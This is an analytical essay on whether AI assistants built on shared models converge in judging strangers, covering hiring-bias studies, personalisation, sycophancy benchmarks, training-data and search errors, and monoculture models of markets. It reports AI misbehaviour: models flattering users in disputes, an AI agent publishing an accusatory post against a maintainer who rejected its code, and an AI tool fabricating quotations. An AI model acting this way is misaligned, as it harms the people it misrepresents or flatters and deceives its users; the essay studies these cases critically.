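To find out how much post-training contributes to agreement, Bone and colleagues tested ten model families whose developers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral, had released both the text predictor and the finished assistant. They used data on real careers and vacancies to generate 760 pairs of applicants, ten for each of 76 occupations. They showed each model a vacancy and a pair of applicants and asked which one to interview.

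In each pair, the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to create eight versions of the same person, each suggesting a black or white man or woman who was either under 35 or over 45. Each model compared each version with the rival 20 times, ten times in each order. The researchers counted the applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not.

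The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. Each applicant faced a single rival for a single vacancy, so one of the two had to lose, and the rate doesn't estimate how many applicants would fail to find work. If all ten models always agreed, the rate would be about 50%. If each model chose independently at random, at least nine of them would reject a given applicant about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). The text predictors were therefore fairly close to chance, while the finished assistants were about a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

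Bone and colleagues then separated demographic bias from other sources of agreement. They averaged each applicant's results over the eight versions, which cancels out the effect of the name and graduation year, and measured how strongly these averages correlated between models. Post-training raised that correlation by .377 for the average pair of models. They also measured whether changes to the name and graduation year moved the models' choices in the same direction. That correlation rose by only .092. Most of the new agreement therefore concerned other things, such as the applicants' skills, job titles and degrees.

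The smaller rise still affected older applicants, whose exclusion rate after post-training was 20.1%, compared with 14.5% for younger applicants. Post-training widened the gap in selection chances between the two groups by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the gap grew in eight of the ten families. The finished assistants' age penalties ranged from about 1 point to nearly 13. Shifts in the treatment of race and gender were less consistent, and a few unusual models accounted for much of them. That fits Lerman and Dover's finding that a trait can count for someone in one model and against them in another. In the hiring test, age was the trait that the models mostly treated the same way.

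AllenAI has released versions of its Olmo model from each stage of post-training, so the researchers could see where the bias against older applicants grew. The penalty doubled from about 5 points to about 10 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. It hardly changed in the later stages, which train the model on preferences between answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in how much applicants' qualifications affected the choice. A single model is weak evidence, but if other model families show the same pattern, it would help explain why separate companies' assistants converge, since many public collections of example answers are widely used.

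The size of the effect depends on how the models are asked to judge applicants. In a second test, Bone and colleagues had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10. The exclusion rate was below 1% for every group before post-training and between 47% and 55% afterwards. Unlike a choice between two applicants, a rating does not guarantee that half will pass, so the exclusion rate depends heavily on the pass mark. In both tests, post-training increased exclusion and older people were affected most, but neither shows how many people real assistants would exclude. All ten model families were also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, unlike the larger commercial models behind many assistants. The larger models may agree more if accuracy makes models more alike, as the leaderboard results suggest.

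### Agreement on merit and agreement in error

Some of this agreement is welcome, as when ten assistants all discard the same fraudulent letter. The worry about shared models is that they will also turn away people whom a well-informed user would have accepted.

Two assistants may often agree because both are usually right or because they make the same mistakes, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show which. Suppose each correctly judges whether a stranger is trustworthy 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree about 82% of strangers and both misjudge 1%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree about everyone and both misjudge 10%, ten times as many.

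To separate merit from error, a researcher needs a source of right answers other than the models. Kim and colleagues' study is the most useful of these on this point because it had one. Their multiple-choice questions came with an answer key. For the hiring task, they rated 450 résumé-job pairs themselves, subtracted their rating from each model's, and checked whether the differences were correlated across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about .65, so when one model rated an applicant higher than the researchers had, the other usually did too.

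That figure probably overstates the models' shared error, because it treats the human ratings as correct. If a researcher marked an applicant too low, every model will appear to have overrated that applicant, and their "errors" will match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. The multiple-choice results don't have this weakness, but answering questions that have a correct answer is less like a personal assistant's task of judging a stranger.

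The likability experiment shows that models broadly reproduce the average person's opinion of a character, but it has no correct answers to check them against, and the average person may be wrong about who would make a good tenant. Bone and colleagues can identify one kind of shared error with some confidence, because a model that prefers the same applicant with a later graduation date is responding to age, not skill. They attribute most of the remaining agreement to merit. As evidence, they measured how closely the wording of each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. Differences in this match accounted for 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% afterwards.

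This is reasonable evidence that the assistants had become better at matching people to jobs, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A groundless preference for certain universities, if all ten models had it, would raise the same correlation as a sound preference for relevant skills. The 17.3% of applicants whom nearly every model passed over therefore includes an unknown mix of people who were a poor match for the job and people who were rejected for groundless reasons that the models shared.

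Terry's letter is hard to place on either side. If most letters like his are fraudulent, an assistant that discards it has read the evidence correctly and is still wrong about Terry. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily treat him better, since it may have learned the signs of this kind of fraud more thoroughly. This could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Once models stop making avoidable errors, many of the errors that remain will be cases where the evidence misleads them all in the same direction.

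Users have little reason to avoid the models that agree most. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm could hire one person. Firms that used the newest models from different companies were the best at hiring applicants whom human raters had scored highly. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the models were accurate enough to make up for it. Landlords in the same town who want good tenants would likewise each be sensible to choose one of the best models available.

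## How users' own preferences make assistants disagree

Thirty landlords who all pick the best model still give it different instructions, and their assistants read different inboxes. One landlord wants a quiet tenant, and another mostly wants someone who can move in on Monday. Two copies of one model could therefore judge the same prospective tenant differently, which is the strongest objection to the idea that assistants sharing a model will reach the same judgment. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who warn that people's decisions may converge, accept that personalised systems and varied prompts could weaken the effect.

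Users' preferences weaken the correlation between assistants' verdicts more when they account for more of each verdict. Suppose an assistant's score for a stranger has two parts, one that is the same in every copy of the model and one that depends on the assistant's own user. The scores follow a bell curve, and each assistant refuses the lowest-scoring 20% of strangers. If only the user's part mattered, a stranger refused by one assistant would have a 20% chance of being refused by another, the same as anyone else. If the two parts contributed equally to the variation in scores, the chance would be about 44%. If the user's part accounted for nine-tenths of the variation, the chance would be 24%.

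### Personal tastes

The closest measurement of what personalisation does comes from choices of web pages and films. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) drew 50 pairs of Facebook pages that each of 1,000 American users already followed, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. As a generic agent, the model was asked only which page it would recommend. As a personalised agent, it was also given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile based on their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

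Both agents favoured popular pages, which made users' choices less distinctive. Distinctiveness fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one, so the loss was about three-fifths smaller with personalisation. Both effects are small, perhaps because the user already liked both pages in every pair, which left the agent little room to choose anything out of character.

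In a second experiment, which gave the agents more choice, each of 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts, and agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number for them. The generic agent's lists were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own. When the agent had a profile drawn from the person's ChatGPT history, its lists were about 0.7 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's own.

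This is good evidence for the objection, since a short profile more than reversed a strong tendency towards the same popular titles. But an unusual list does not necessarily reflect its user's tastes. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual lists from their personalised agents, except when the agent had seen their own choices from the same catalogue. Personalised agents also tended to narrow the range of each person's choices. A landlord's assistant that has learned from his past tenants might likewise keep choosing the same sort of person, and pass over someone he would have taken a chance on.

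Matz and colleagues did not test choices between people, and landlords probably differ less about tenants than filmgoers do about films. Almost all landlords want the rent on time and no complaints from the neighbours. Thirty landlords could each give their assistant personal instructions, all worded differently, and the assistants would still look for the same kind of tenant.

### Background and instructions

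An assistant may also know things about its user that have no obvious bearing on the verdict, such as where they live. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested whether a user's country changes the advice that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gives. He rewrote 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, as requests for advice. One was written as if from a parent whose son had just said he was gay. He sent the model each request once without a country and once for each of 12 countries, which he named in an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". In a separate step, the same model placed each piece of advice on the survey's original scale.

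The country made almost no difference to the substance of the advice. The average shift was 0.108 standard deviations, about half the conventional threshold for a small effect, and no country produced a statistically significant shift. In three-quarters of the comparisons where the survey had figures for the country, the advice stayed at the same point on the scale. When it moved, it moved towards the country's values 60% of the time. The advice became softer or sharper in tone more readily than it changed position.

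Pourdavood deliberately chose questions that divide nations, including several on gender and tolerance, where Claude's training strongly favours one side. A tenancy enquiry touches fewer fixed principles, so context might affect the answer more. A single sentence about a country also tells an assistant much less than years of email would, and the user in the study never asked for advice that followed local values. Pourdavood cites earlier work by Tao and colleagues in which telling GPT models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71–81% of cases. Explicit requests seem to change a model's answers more than background facts do, which matters because many users never write such requests.

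A fixed position can also help the person being judged. Claude gave the most tolerant possible answer to all eight survey questions about unwelcome neighbours, such as immigrants and drug addicts, and none of the 90 countries surveyed was as tolerant on all eight. An assistant that screened tenants as tolerantly would be more welcoming than many landlords, though survey answers are poor evidence of how a model would rank forty enquiries from prospective tenants.

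### Taking the user's side

Assistants tend to favour their users when the users are party to a quarrel. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too much or flattering them. Counting sympathetic phrases would overstate it, because kind and honest replies contain them too. *FIGS* (2026) criticises some of the scores in *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of sycophancy tests, for this reason. Another of the tests measures sycophancy more directly by giving a model the same quarrel from each side in turn.

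For that test, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had cleared the writer of every post. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and 11 models judged both versions. On average, the models cleared the narrator in both versions for 48% of the conflicts. Claude and Gemini did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and several of the smaller open models in more than 60%.

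Part of that may come from the rewriting. Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Excluding those posts lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. A model may also be responding to a one-sided account more than to the user. When Cheng and colleagues put the stories into the third person, so that the user no longer appeared as a party, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rate for Meta's Llama-70B hardly changed.

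Most of these studies query the model through the developer interface, but the public uses an app that adds the company's instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of the paired conflicts through both in spring 2026. The table gives the share in which the model cleared both parties.

| Model | Developer access | Consumer app |
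|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four took the user's side more often in the app, and DeepSeek's did so about half as often. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps was responsible. The gaps show that the product around a model can matter a good deal, so two companies that rent the same model may sell assistants that judge differently, though customers of the same company get the same product. The rates are probably somewhat high, since these conflicts came from the same rewritten posts that Wang checked.

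Assistants that side with users also push the people in a quarrel further apart. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to make amends, and trusted the chatbot more. In the published version of the study, participants wrote open letters to the other party. The Decoder reports that 75% apologised or admitted fault after using the unflattering chatbot, compared with 50% after using the flattering one.

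### Everyday disputes and borderline verdicts

Models disagree more about such quarrels than about who is likeable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 posts from the same forum to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The possible verdicts were to blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or to ask for more information. Pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of the posts, with an average of 71%. The 34 models that rated invented students were nearly unanimous, but those students were designed to be easy to tell apart, while people post to the forum because they aren't sure who was wrong.

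The same two researchers found less agreement in an earlier study, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025). MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that study's results as Krippendorff's alpha values from −0.64 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Models' agreement with people is also inconsistent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and on average the models cleared the writer in 51% of them.

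Some disagreement arises even when the same model reads the same post twice, because it chooses its words partly at random. If the model has a 99% probability of refusing, two runs will differ about 2% of the time. At 55%, they will differ about half the time. If ten assistants share the model and receive the same input, the chance that all ten refuse is about 90% in the first case and one in 400 in the second. Ordinary sampling therefore gives borderline people a good chance that at least one assistant won't refuse them, but it does very little for someone the model is almost certain to refuse, unless a designer adds more randomness on purpose.

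The measurements fit this. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, repeat verdicts on an unchanged post differed in only 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Small edits to the story were most likely to change the verdict on posts where the model's verdict also varied between runs. Across all edits, 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with only 9% of verdicts against the other party. When Klem and Peters submitted each pair of stories to the apps three times, the result on whether the app cleared both sides was the same in 91% of cases. Claude's answers to the values survey were even more consistent. It gave the same answer five times in a row on 40 of 47 questions, even at the highest randomness setting.

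Changing how the model received the task altered more verdicts than chance did. Retelling a post without the forum's jargon, in the first or third person, changed 24% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where a company normally puts its standing instructions, changed about 22%. The 22% figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so it overrepresents the unstable kinds compared with the forum. Even so, it is serious evidence for the objection, because it shows that copies of one model can reach different verdicts when neither the facts nor the request has changed.

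### Quarrels and first contacts

Disagreement is therefore most likely when each side of a dispute consults an assistant separately. Suppose a tenant and her former landlord argue over a deposit, and each asks an assistant who is being unreasonable. They describe different events, or leave out different details of the same events, and each assistant favours its own user. If both use ChatGPT, the app rates suggest that both might be told they were right nearly half the time. A single model would not then turn everyone against the tenant, since her own assistant, and probably her sister's, would support her.

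But when she writes to thirty new landlords, the assistants assessing her work for them, not for her or her sister, and none of the landlords knows her. They have no opinion of her yet for their assistants to agree with. The assistants' notes differ in what they contain about the landlords, but none mention her. If most of the landlords have also kept the default settings and want roughly the same things from a tenant, little except chance will make thirty copies of one model judge her differently, and chance helps her only if she is near the borderline.

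Two assistants could judge the same stranger differently if one of them had a private fact about him. Anne's assistant had no information connecting Terry with her father, and almost any user might tell an assistant to throw away scams. If her brother had once mentioned to his assistant, a copy of the same model, that their father worked with a man called Terry, it might have put the letter at the top of his inbox.

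## How one account of a person reaches every assistant

If Anne's brother tells only his own assistant about Terry, no other assistant will have that information. But if someone falsely writes on a local forum that Terry pesters bereaved families for money, any assistant that looks Terry up could find the post. Even two models with different weights and training can reach the same verdict about someone if they read the same page.

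Such a page can reach an assistant through the model's training data or through a web search. An error usually takes months to spread through training data and can stay there for as long as people use the model. Through search, an error or its correction can spread within days.

### Pages in the training data

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. More than 99% of the text on which OpenAI first trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from publicly accessible sources, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by four Canadian privacy regulators. The sources included social media and discussion forums, where people post opinions and false statements about others. Some of this material was decades old. The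 person described may not have known it was online, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026).

A new page can't influence a model until a crawl copies it and a new model is trained on that copy. OpenAI began preparing GPT-3.5's training data months before it launched ChatGPT. If an author deletes a page the day after the crawl, the copy stays in the training data and can still influence the model.

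Removing a person from a finished model is also hard. OpenAI told the regulators that this was not currently feasible, because the weights contain no stored copy to delete. Instead, the company adds the person's details to a blocklist, which stops them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, and filters them out of future training runs. It takes either step only if it can verify that the information belongs uniquely to the person asking, which is difficult for someone with a common name. A blocklist may also do little for someone an assistant is judging, since the assistant can rank their enquiry thirty-eighth out of forty without writing anything the list would catch.

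Blocking names can be clumsy, as ChatGPT's users saw in late 2024, when the chatbot began to stop with an error at certain names. Willison (2024) lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court. The reason for blocking "David Mayer" was less clear. ZME Science reports that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The company fixed that name within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that others still caused an error.

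The errors affected only OpenAI's consumer apps. Products that used its models through the developer interface worked normally, so a correction made in the app did not reach every assistant built on the same models. In the app, the block also affected people who shared a name with someone on the list. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the chat ended if the name "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in the user's prompt. A landlord who asked the app to make a shortlist from forty enquiries that weekend, one of them signed by a David Mayer, would presumably have got an error.

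OpenAI has since tried to keep private people's identifying details out of its training data. It told the Canadian regulators about a new tool that masks names, phone numbers and other such details before training, and that distinguishes private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. The federal commissioner accepted that the tool, together with OpenAI's other measures, could significantly reduce the risk to private people. The evidence for the tool's accuracy came from OpenAI's own evaluations. If the tool works as OpenAI described, the forum post about Terry could enter the next model's training data with his name masked. An assistant could still find the original post by searching, and other developers would not have to mask his name.

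A model can also produce a false account of someone that nobody has published. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had accused him of a crime, according to the complaint the privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. The answer was right about his home town and the number of his sons, and close on the age gap between them. These details could have made the rest more believable to someone who knew him slightly.

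When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he got a standard reply. The false story stopped appearing after OpenAI changed ChatGPT to search the web when users ask about a person, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). OpenAI says the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb replies that the false information may still be in the model and that Holmen has no way to check. About 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, with the Irish regulator now leading it.

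Holmen's case involved one chatbot inventing a story, not many assistants repeating a shared account. The story could have become a shared account if a user had believed it and posted it online.

### Pages found by search

Search results go into the model's input without changing its weights, so a false page or a correction can influence a verdict as soon as the search engine lists it.

One false account can reach several companies' models. A Swedish medical researcher, Osmanovic Thunström, invented a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT all began to repeat the claims. The models had few other sources on the invented disease. They also have few sources on most private people, about whom the web may hold only a page or two.

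The closest real case involving a person began in February 2026, when an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project requires a human contributor. The agent, which ran on a program called OpenClaw, responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison 2026).

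Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Commenters generally did so where people had linked directly to the agent's post, and less where they had linked to his own account or the full exchange. An assistant's verdict might likewise depend on which page the search returned first. Shambaugh hoped that a person who found the post would ask him about it or read the original exchange, but he was concerned that an assistant screening his job application might do neither (Mason, 2026).

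At the time, 404 Media noted that nobody could tell from the available information whether the agent had acted on its own. It later emerged that the account had been active for 59 hours without a break, and its anonymous operator said they had not told it to write the post. In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said it was more likely than not that the agent had acted on its own. The answer affects who is responsible, but an assistant that found the post would read the same words either way.

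A second AI tool soon added false information about him. On February 13 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the incident that included quotations Shambaugh had never written. According to Techdirt, the reporter had tried to use Anthropic's Claude to extract quotes from Shambaugh's blog, which blocks AI crawlers. Two days later the site replaced the story with an editor's note, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports. In the note, *Editor's Note* (2026), Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

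Two days is short compared with the life of a language model, but an archived copy of the story survived, and Shambaugh himself linked to it when he explained the mistake. His block on crawlers also kept AI tools from reading his own account, while they could still read other people's. He spent some time trying to turn the block off but couldn't work out how.

The agent later stopped running, but shutting down an agent does not by itself delete what it has published. A right to correct false statements might not have helped Shambaugh either. He told Weiss that he did not consider the post libellous, because the untrue parts did not seriously damage his reputation. Some of the damaging parts were true, he said, but would have been shameful only if he had rejected a person. An assistant could check every fact in such a post and still judge him unfavourably.

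Repetition can make a single account look better supported than it is. Suppose an accusation is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks it up, and each page has an 80% chance of being right. One page making the accusation raises the chance that it is true to 80%, and three independent pages raise it to about 98%. If two of the three pages copied the other, the chance stays at 80%. An assistant that finds a post, a news story about the post and a forum thread about the news story may treat them as three independent sources when only one of them had any evidence.

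### How one refusal can lead to the next

The agent posted about Shambaugh after its code was rejected. When an assistant refuses a person, the refusal can also leave a record, such as a bad review or a public warning, and another assistant may read it when judging the same person. If that assistant also refuses and leaves a record, the next refusal becomes even more likely. Through this feedback loop, one unlucky judgment can give a person a bad reputation.

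Suppose someone approaches ten strangers one after another, and each stranger's assistant looks the person up first. An assistant that finds nothing refuses 20% of the time, and each earlier refusal it finds adds 10 percentage points. If every refusal leaves a public trace, the average chance of refusal rises to about 47% at the tenth stranger. Early luck also has a lasting effect. Someone the first assistant refuses has about a 64% chance of refusal at the tenth stranger, compared with about 43% for an identical person the first assistant accepts.

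If only one refusal in a hundred leaves a trace, however, the average chance at the tenth stranger is 20.2%, so the loop hardly matters. That rate is probably closer to the truth for personal assistants at present. When Anne's assistant throws away Terry's letter, it doesn't publish a warning about him, and even Terry doesn't find out. Spam reports are one exception, since an email provider can pool them across its users. The loop would be much stronger if assistants routinely posted reviews of the people they dealt with or exchanged notes about them.

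According to noyb, ChatGPT by default feeds users' conversations back into the system for training, so a false answer about a person might in principle also help shape a later model. But the Canadian investigation reports that OpenAI used only a subset of conversations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and first ran a filter to remove some identifying details, which would make this less likely.

Models that interact directly can develop a shared bias even if none of them starts with it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a language model play a naming game in pairs. Each copy chose a name from a list, gained points if its partner chose the same one, and lost points otherwise. It could see only its own recent rounds. Whole groups settled on a single name without central coordination. Some names won more often than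 chance would predict, even when individual copies had shown no initial preference between them.

Such a bias could arise if copies, after failing to match, give up one name slightly more readily than another. A test of their first choices would not detect this, and many rounds of play could magnify it. The researchers also found that a committed minority that kept using a different name could get the rest of the group to adopt it. If assistants behaved similarly when they exchanged opinions about people, a few that persistently gave someone a bad report might change the others' opinions. Auditing each assistant alone would not reveal this risk.

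The comparison with landlords' assistants is loose, though. The game rewarded copies for agreeing, whereas a landlord's assistant gains nothing by matching another's verdict. Landlords' assistants also don't normally talk to each other about enquirers. A choice between arbitrary names is also easier to sway than a judgment about a person, because no name is better than another and a player has no reason to hold out.

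Nobody has yet documented a case in which assistants caused a person to be excluded from a whole kind of opportunity. Shambaugh told Weiss in March 2026 that he was still volunteering and was more excited about it than before. Shared records such as tenant screening files and secret blacklists of workers have excluded people, but landlords and employers consulted those on purpose. An assistant may come across a hostile page without its user knowing, so the lack of documented cases is less reassuring than it sounds.

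For better evidence, researchers could give assistants from several companies the same forty enquiries, add one hostile page about an invented enquirer to the search results in half the runs, and count how many more assistants leave that person off the shortlist when the page is included.

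## How shared refusals add up, and when they cost people something

A hostile page or a model's unfavourable judgment does a person little harm if only one of the ten people she approaches acts on it. Suppose the woman looking for a flat writes to ten landlords, each of whom refuses 20% of enquirers. The average enquirer gets two refusals whether or not the landlords agree, but agreement concentrates the refusals on fewer people. If the landlords judge independently, her chance of being refused by all ten is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all follow the same judgment, it is one in five. Agreement also helps some people, because the share of enquirers whom nobody refuses rises from 11% to 80%.

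### Between independence and a single verdict

Most assistants will fall between these extremes, and the beta-binomial model gives a simple way to work out what happens there. It supposes that everyone has a personal chance of refusal, perhaps 5% for one enquirer and 60% for another, and that each landlord then decides independently using that chance. The chances vary between people along a curve called a beta distribution. Let p be the average refusal rate and ρ the correlation between two landlords' verdicts on the same person, from 0 for independent verdicts to 1 for identical ones. The chance that k landlords all refuse someone is

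a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

Each factor is the chance that the next landlord refuses someone whom all the earlier ones refused. With p at 20% and ρ at 0.1, a is 1.8 and b is 7.2. The first landlord refuses 20% of people, the second refuses 28% of those whom the first refused, and the tenth refuses 60% of those with nine refusals. Multiplying the ten factors gives about a 0.017% chance that all ten landlords refuse the same person.

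| Correlation between two verdicts | Share of people who get ten refusals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% (one in ten million) |
| 0.1 | 0.017% (one in 6,000) |
| 0.3 | 0.7% (one in 140) |
| 0.5 | 3.4% (one in 29) |
| 1 | 20% (one in five) |

Even a slight correlation between decisions makes a person much more likely to be refused everywhere. At a correlation of 0.1, this is about 1,600 times as likely as it would be if the decisions were independent, but it is still rare. If 100,000 renters each wrote to ten landlords, about 17 would be refused by all ten. At a correlation of 0.5, about 3,400 would be, roughly a sixth as many as if all ten landlords always gave the same answer.

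The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less than the correlation. In the earlier example, where the model and the user contributed equally to an assistant's score, the correlation between two verdicts is about 0.3. The share with ten refusals is 0.8% when calculated directly from the bell-curve scores, close to the 0.7% from the formula.

A market with a few models works differently, because landlords who share a model always make the same decision about an applicant. Suppose there are three models, used by 50%, 30% and 20% of landlords, and each independently refuses 20% of people. All three models refuse 0.8% of people (0.2 cubed), so every landlord turns them down. Others are refused by only one or two models but happen to pick only landlords who use those models. For example, if only the two most popular models refuse someone, there is an 11% chance that all ten landlords they apply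 to use one of those two. In total, about 1.2% of people are refused by all ten landlords. Applying to ninety more would lower this to 0.8% but no further, because all three models refuse the people who remain.

For real models, 1.2% is probably too low because they share many errors. But some landlords will read their own messages. If eight of the ten follow one verdict and the other two judge independently, the share of people refused by all ten falls from 20% to 0.8%. A few independent readers protect people well when refusals are fairly rare. They help less at higher rates, such as the 41.8% of applications that Pymetrics did not recommend in the data Bommasani and colleagues studied. At that rate, all ten would still refuse 7% of people.

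### A fixed number of flats

All these calculations assume that each landlord refuses the same share of people no matter how closely the landlords' decisions agree. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) drops that assumption, and much of the problem disappears. In its model, firms compete for applicants, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. The firms all want the best people but have only a noisy estimate of each applicant's quality. They share one estimate under monoculture and form their own under polyculture. Each firm makes offers to all applicants it estimates to be above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoffs adjust until every job is filled.

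For example, a town might have 100 people who each want a flat and ten landlords who own 80 flats between them. If the landlords all judge applicants the same way, each can refuse the bottom 20 and the flats will still fill. If they judge independently and each refuses only 20%, practically everyone gets an offer, which is more people than the flats can hold. The landlords would then raise their cutoffs until each refused about 85% of applicants, because the chance of being refused by all ten would be 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.2. Either way, 20 people end up without a flat. Comparing shared and independent judgments at the same 20% refusal rate is misleading here because it assumes there are enough flats for everyone.

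Hedden and Raghavan make the same point with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that take turns hiring one person each. If the firms share an algorithm that could rank the candidates in any order, C comes last in two of the six orders and so goes jobless one time in three. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C goes jobless in the six pairs where the first firm takes A and the second prefers B to C, and in the six where the first firm takes B and the second prefers A to C. Those 12 pairs out of 36 again give C a one-in-three chance of going jobless.

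Separate algorithms can leave out someone whom no firm ranks last. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, they hire A and C, and B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. Hedden and Raghavan use this example against the fear that monoculture would shut out the same people year after year. Under a shared ranking, the person left out changes when someone new is ranked last. This argument works well for job applicants, whose rank can change as they gain experience and credentials, but it is weaker for someone whom a model scores lower because of a lasting habit of phrasing.

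Peng and Garg find that monoculture is even better for applicants on average. If one firm wants an applicant, they all do, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. However, applicants below the shared cutoff gain nothing by trying elsewhere, whereas under polyculture every extra application is another chance. Peng and Garg see some merit in extra applications not helping, because people who apply most widely tend to be better off. US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared application form, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. But the woman writing to landlords loses her main way of dealing with a refusal, which is to write to somebody else.

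The argument about numbers also applies to groups. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten of whom belong to some minority. If nothing is known about the algorithms and every ranking is equally likely, the chance that those ten all go jobless is about one in 17 trillion, whether the firms share one algorithm or use separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms needn't all rank the ten last to leave them jobless, since people can go jobless without being at the bottom of any list, as B did. Knowledge about the algorithms can favor either system. If every available algorithm puts some group last, monoculture is certain to exclude a whole group, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm does so, only polyculture could exclude a whole group.

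In a hiring test of language models by Bone and colleagues, the share of applicants whom nearly every finished assistant passed over ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age, and age accounted for most of the difference. Using several models gives older applicants little protection if most of the models are biased against them. Bias seems to vary more among human employers. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) cite a study by Kline and others in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who applied to one of those firms could expect fairer treatment at many other firms.

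### Whether a shared model chooses well

If a shared model changes who goes without a flat, the quality of its decisions matters. A small example shows how a more accurate model can produce worse decisions than a less accurate one.

Two landlords have one flat each, and three people apply, one of whom will be a bad tenant. A landlord judging alone ranks the bad tenant first 10% of the time and second 30% of the time. A model ranks the bad tenant first 5% of the time and second 28% of the time. Neither can tell the two good tenants apart. The landlords choose in random order, and whoever goes second takes the highest-ranked person left.

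If both landlords judge for themselves, the bad tenant gets a flat in 32.5% of cases. If both use the better model, this rises to 33%, because the second landlord takes the next name on the same list instead of making a fresh judgment that might correct the first. Yet neither landlord would gain by giving up the model while the other kept it, since their own chance of getting the bad tenant would rise from 16.5% to 16.9%. Each landlord benefits from picking more accurately when going first, but leaves the other with a worse choice.

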